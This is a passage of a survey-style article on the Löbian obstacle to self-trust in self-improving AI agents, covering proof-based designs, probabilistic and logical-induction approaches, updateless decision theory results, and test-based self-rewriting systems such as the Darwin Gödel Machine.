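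Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected that the agent must treat κ as an unknown finite number, although people outside the system know that any number will do. Adding this knowledge to the theory would make it inconsistent. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom implies that Tκ is consistent if κ > 0. So if Tκ proved even that κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

This weakens the agent's trust in copies of its prover. If a copy reports that it has proved a theorem of arithmetic that does not mention κ, the agent can infer only that the theorem holds if κ > 0. If the copy reports that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent can infer only that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Using the same theory throughout may not preserve strength either. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a report by Fallenstein, *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization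 of parametric polymorphism*.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) partially implements a related method, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program that helps people write and check proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Its example is an operating system that can replace itself with any new version but must never overwrite a certain file. Before each replacement, the system demands a proof that, for every t, the new version and any updates it permits are safe for t updates. The proof may assume t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Inferring from this proof that the new version is safe for t updates takes t + 1 such cardinals. But the replacement counts as one update, so proving the old version safe for t + 1 updates takes only t + 1 cardinals. Every version can therefore make the same demand of the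 next.

The whole system therefore needs n such cardinals for every finite n, which goes well beyond ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proofs of these principles in HOL4 but left building a working self-modifying system for later. MIRI reported that the work ran into difficulties the earlier theory had not made obvious, chiefly with how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object. Kumar then tried to prove a theorem about several rewrites by agents in a toy world called Botworld. In the interview *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar called this a massive undertaking that had produced much of the necessary infrastructure and a better idea of what building a prototype agent would require.

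### Assertible instead of true

Weaver proposed changing what an agent must establish before it acts. Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", to the agent's theory, which means roughly that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The theory can infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but it has no general axiom that lets it infer φ from "φ is assertible". Such an axiom would imply that every justification is sound, including those that depend on the axiom itself. For statements that use the predicate, the logic also drops the principle that either a statement or its negation holds. The theory proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the theory still cannot prove that it is consistent.

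The agent then follows one extra rule, under which "φ is assertible" licenses any action that φ licenses. If a copy of its prover has proved φ, or if the agent knows that its own code would prove φ, it can act as though it had proved φ itself. If it knows that each φ(n) is provable, it can infer that "φ(n) holds for every n" is assertible and act as though it had proved that statement. This reasoning is safe only if the underlying arithmetic is sound, in which case the theory never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. If the arithmetic is PA plus the axiom "PA proves a contradiction", the theory is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

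Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder, because the parent has to vouch for every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggested letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which defeats most of the purpose of building it. An alternative gives each agent its own constant, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Agent 1 may act if it proves that the goal will be assertible κ₁ times over (assertibly assertible, and so on), agent 2 needs κ₂ times, and each agent can approve the next. The theory is consistent because ordinary natural numbers satisfy any finite collection of these equations. They cannot satisfy all of the equations at once, since they cannot decrease forever. The agents can still procrastinate, because the rule allows every agent to leave the goal to the next one.

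Weaver doubted that the delegation problem, as posed, could be solved without such nonstandard devices. Fallenstein's sound sequence, from the same month, is such a solution for goals that require a checkable property to hold at every time. For unrestricted goals, Armstrong and Fallenstein's result supports Weaver's doubt, at least for sequences of theories that fully trust one another.

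## Does the problem remain for agents that do not act on proofs?

All the designs so far are for agents that act only on proof. Real agents will be uncertain about most things, including mathematics, and people rely on their own later judgement without proving anything about it. Löb's theorem may therefore limit only agents that nobody will build.

### The dispute over relevance

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on software verification, made this objection in 2013 in the comments on a LessWrong post, *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, but engineers verify many useful programs because they write programs that are easy to verify. Steinhardt argued that a self-improving AI could do the same. Before replacing the function that chooses its actions, it could sort the possible states of the world into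 finitely many groups and list every move between groups that might occur. Questions about the new function then become questions about a finite diagram, which a program can always answer. Or the AI could require a proof of safety for each replacement and accept that it would reject those that are safe but not provably safe.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from this last proposal, and that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. The proposal fails for the most important replacements, successors that will approve further replacements by the same rule. Steinhardt considered the proposal safe because the AI would accept only what it had proved safe. But the AI cannot infer "this is safe" from "there is a proof that this is safe" when the proofs are its own. A finite diagram helps when someone can describe what the successor will do. But the first AI in a long line has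 to judge whether the millionth is safe, and a much smarter AI will have designed that one on principles the first doesn't know.

To find where they disagreed, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. Fallenstein predicted that the emulation would lose its values, stop working, or realize that ordinary reasoning could not make it confident enough in the changes and give up most of them. Steinhardt thought there was probably a way of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, that escapes Löb's theorem and is still safe enough. Fallenstein thought this was possible but not very likely.

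Another commenter described a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box with a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The module could still let the AI replace a slow sorting routine in its own code with a faster one, since a proof that both routines always return the same list is enough and does not require trusting the AI's future proofs. The difficulty begins when the AI tries to replace the safety module with a better one that will judge plans the old module could not have assessed.

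The same disagreement appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the grantmaker compiled while considering a grant to MIRI. One of its advisers thought the obstacle was probably not a problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use, but added that anyone who finds the question easy to settle has probably not engaged with MIRI's case. Another adviser expected AI systems to reason by heuristics and to use logic only where it helps.

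Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, and noted that people more or less trust themselves. But Soares also argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates something that doesn't work, and that diagonalization, which means building a statement about a system's own evaluation of that statement, is not limited to logic-based systems. The point about diagonalization is right, but it doesn't show that every heuristic fails in the same way. Human self-trust seems to work tolerably well, and nobody has identified a formal system that it approximates.

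### Reasoning about a smarter successor

An agent that never proves anything may avoid the Löbian obstacle and still face the general problem of how to reason reliably about a successor smarter than itself, which is called "Vingean reflection". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents the obstacle as a narrower problem within Vingean reflection, that of how an agent can gain very high confidence in agents that reason as it does without falling into paradoxes of self-reference.

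Fallenstein and Soares defended the study of proof-based agents in a 2015 report, *Vingean Reflection*. In its abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But they argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, cannot express the problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain why in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The usual model assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows the exact policy that self will follow, so the question of trust does not arise. A proof-based agent can know the rule its successor follows without knowing what the rule will recommend. Fallenstein and Soares therefore considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

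Soares and Fallenstein also point out that people use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software, and that an AI might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself. They admit a large gap between checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement and checking an artificial general running a whole war.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

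Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász made the first serious attempt to replace proofs with probabilities, in a 2013 draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. As Yudkowsky put the idea in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a system must assign probabilities to whatever it can neither prove nor disprove. Write P(φ) for the probability that the system assigns to φ. The draft's reflection principle covers every statement φ and all fractions a and b:

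if a < P(φ) < b, then the system is certain that a < P(φ) < b.

The system's beliefs about its own probabilities are thus accurate to within any margin of error, but not exact. Christiano and his coauthors proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies this principle.

The inexactness keeps paradoxes out. Let S be the statement "the system assigns S a probability of less than 30%".

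- If P(S) were below 30%, the system would be certain of that. But that is just what S asserts, so P(S) would be 100%.
- If P(S) were above 30%, the system would be certain that S is false, so P(S) would be 0.

So P(S) is exactly 30%. The system cannot be certain of this exact value, because it would then be certain that S is false. It is certain that P(S) lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, between 29.99% and 30.01%, and so on for every margin. It also gives a 30% chance to P(S) being just under 30%.

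Löb's proof also fails for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing in April 2013 that the theorem does not hold there. One reason is that the proof relies on □(φ → ψ) and □φ together giving □ψ, which can fail if □φ means "the system is more than 99% sure of φ". A system that is just over 99% sure of both φ → ψ and φ may be only a little over 98% sure of ψ, because the doubts can add up.

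Fallenstein found in 2014 that the procrastination paradox, in which an agent always leaves a task to its later selves, returns in this setting. In a short version, the agent has a single button, and at step n it presses the button only if P(B) is less than 1 − 1/n, where B is the statement "the agent presses the button at some step". The agent therefore needs more and more confidence to wait, at least 50% at step 2 and at least 99% at step 100. Suppose P(B) were 95%. The system would be certain that P(B) is less than 96%, and so certain that the agent will have pressed the button by step 25. But then P(B) would be 100%. The same argument rules out every other value below 100%. So P(B) is 100%, which is never less than 1 − 1/n, and the agent never presses the button. It is certain that it will press the button at some step, but also certain, for each particular step, that it won't press it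 then.

This result shows that probabilities alone do not remove the danger of too much self-trust, but it leaves open whether probabilities provide enough trust for an agent to approve a successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, reports that, as far as was known, no one there had settled whether Christiano's system overcomes the Löbian obstacle. The system also cannot be run, because no program can compute its probabilities.

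### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them over time. A computer can run it, but far too slowly for practical use. The algorithm treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and it sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

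Self-trust follows from this condition. Take a list of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, with a threshold pₙ for each, and let f(n) be some day later than day n. Simple programs must be able to generate all of these. Let Hₙ be the event that on day f(n) the inductor's probability for φₙ is above pₙ. The theorem states that, on day n,

expected value of (φₙ and Hₙ) ≥ pₙ × expected value of Hₙ,

apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor supposes today that it will later be more than 90% sure of a statement, it is already at least about 90% sure of that statement on that supposition. Otherwise a trader could keep making money from the difference between today's price and the later one. To avoid paradoxes like the 30% sentence, the theorem doesn't treat Hₙ as simply true or false. Its value rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the later probability moves from pₙ to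 slightly above it.

This is close to what a parent needs to believe about a successor, and the inductor believes it without working out its later probabilities. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. It doesn't establish when the error will be small, so an agent can't use it to determine whether to rely on its later beliefs in a decision it has to make today. It also concerns the same algorithm after more time to think, whereas a parent may want to build a different program. And because an inductor has beliefs but no goal or actions, the theorem doesn't establish whether a successor with good beliefs would act well on them.

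### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025) addresses the missing part, decisions. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They work with updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. For example, a perfect predictor might toss a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an ordinary agent would like to bind itself to pay, since that commitment is worth $45 on average. If it has not done so, it refuses to pay when it sees heads. A UDT agent pays without needing to bind itself.

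The first theorem of Demski and colleagues is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, in a single step. The theorem assumes fairness, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. For example, if the first policy has a robot alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the second has it only pretend to. Fairness makes the two policies equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust.

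UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which allows trust but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green $2, so it picks red and can end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. Together with fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption"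 that its own decisions are good.

In a third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. It knows that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0, but not what they will be, as Vinge's principle requires. Each self-modification may fix only one response to one observation, and may not trigger further modifications. Fixing a response is worth the same as giving that response anyway. The agent compares fixing a later response now with leaving it to the rule. Fixing it can be worth no more than the best pair of present and later actions. If leaving it to the rule is worth at least as much as that pair, and the rule's separate choices coordinate well, fixing it gains nothing.

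Much of the trust is still assumed. To value the rule's choice this highly, the agent must know how good the choice will be, or overestimate it, before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding the move, and say it almost violates Vinge's principle. They hope to relax the assumption with something like logical induction, but a UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

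Löb's theorem plays no part in these proofs, so they show that self-trust without proof can be consistent. But the question has changed since 2013. The modifications in these theorems commit an agent to particular responses, and an agent with no reason to make such modifications might still be unable to judge a successor that has more memory and reasons better.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form statements about its own beliefs. It proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency by weakening the agent's general confidence that what it believes is true.

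### Testing instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, adapts Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine but tests each rewrite instead of requiring a proof. A language model edits the code of a programming agent, the new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and promising versions are kept in an archive as starting points for further edits. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

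If an agent tests its rewrites instead of proving them safe, no version has to prove anything about the next, so the Löbian obstacle never arises. But each tested rewrite carries its own risk of error, which was Yudkowsky's original reason for wanting proofs. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) points out that gains on a benchmark do not establish safety, or improvement on anything the benchmark does not measure.

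Statistics can deal with part of this problem. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a rewrite only if a separate round of tests supports it, and they limit the total risk across all rewrites. If the first rewrite may carry a 0.5% chance of error, and the allowed chance halves with each later rewrite, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that is not an improvement stays below 1%. This answers Yudkowsky's worry about small risks that add up over many rewrites. However, later rewrites need stronger evidence, and the guarantee covers only the objective that the tests measure.

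That last restriction can undo all the progress. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of programs that face, say, ten tasks under a time limit. The first program can solve all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but loses the ability to solve another. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update passes a perfectly accurate test with that time limit. An occasional test with a longer limit would expose the loss.

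Moser and colleagues also use diagonalization to show that no automatic test that always gives a verdict can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any such test, there is a program that runs the test on itself, then fails if the test accepts it and succeeds if the test rejects it. This supports Soares's remark that diagonalization is not specific to logic. But this is a worst case, and a time limit rules it out because the program cannot finish running the test on itself in time. Fallenstein distinguished this undecidability from the Löbian obstacle. A test can still be useful if it misses some good programs, whereas Löb's theorem makes a proof-based parent reject nearly exact copies of itself.

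### Proofs written by AI

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted in 2013 that proofs about large programs needed human help. Amin observes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that language models can now propose a change to a system with a proof that the change preserves the properties the system needs.

This makes the suggester in the 2013 design look much more realistic. A language model can fill that role, while a small verifier decides whether to accept each suggestion. Amin builds self-modifying systems this way. One is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), in which each level can change the rules of the level below. Before a change is made, Lean, a proof checker, must verify a proof that existing programs will behave as before. The system accepts a rule under which applying the number 2 to 3 and 4 multiplies all three to give 24, because that expression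 previously had no meaning. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result.

Getting better at writing proofs does not remove the obstacle, because the proof A1 needs doesn't exist in its theory unless that theory is inconsistent. Amin's tower avoids the problem because each proof concerns what a particular change does, and people outside the system decide to trust the checker. The rules for accepting changes can also change, with approval from one level up, but the core of Lean stays fixed and trusted. Amin lists the theory of repeating such approvals from level to level as an open question.
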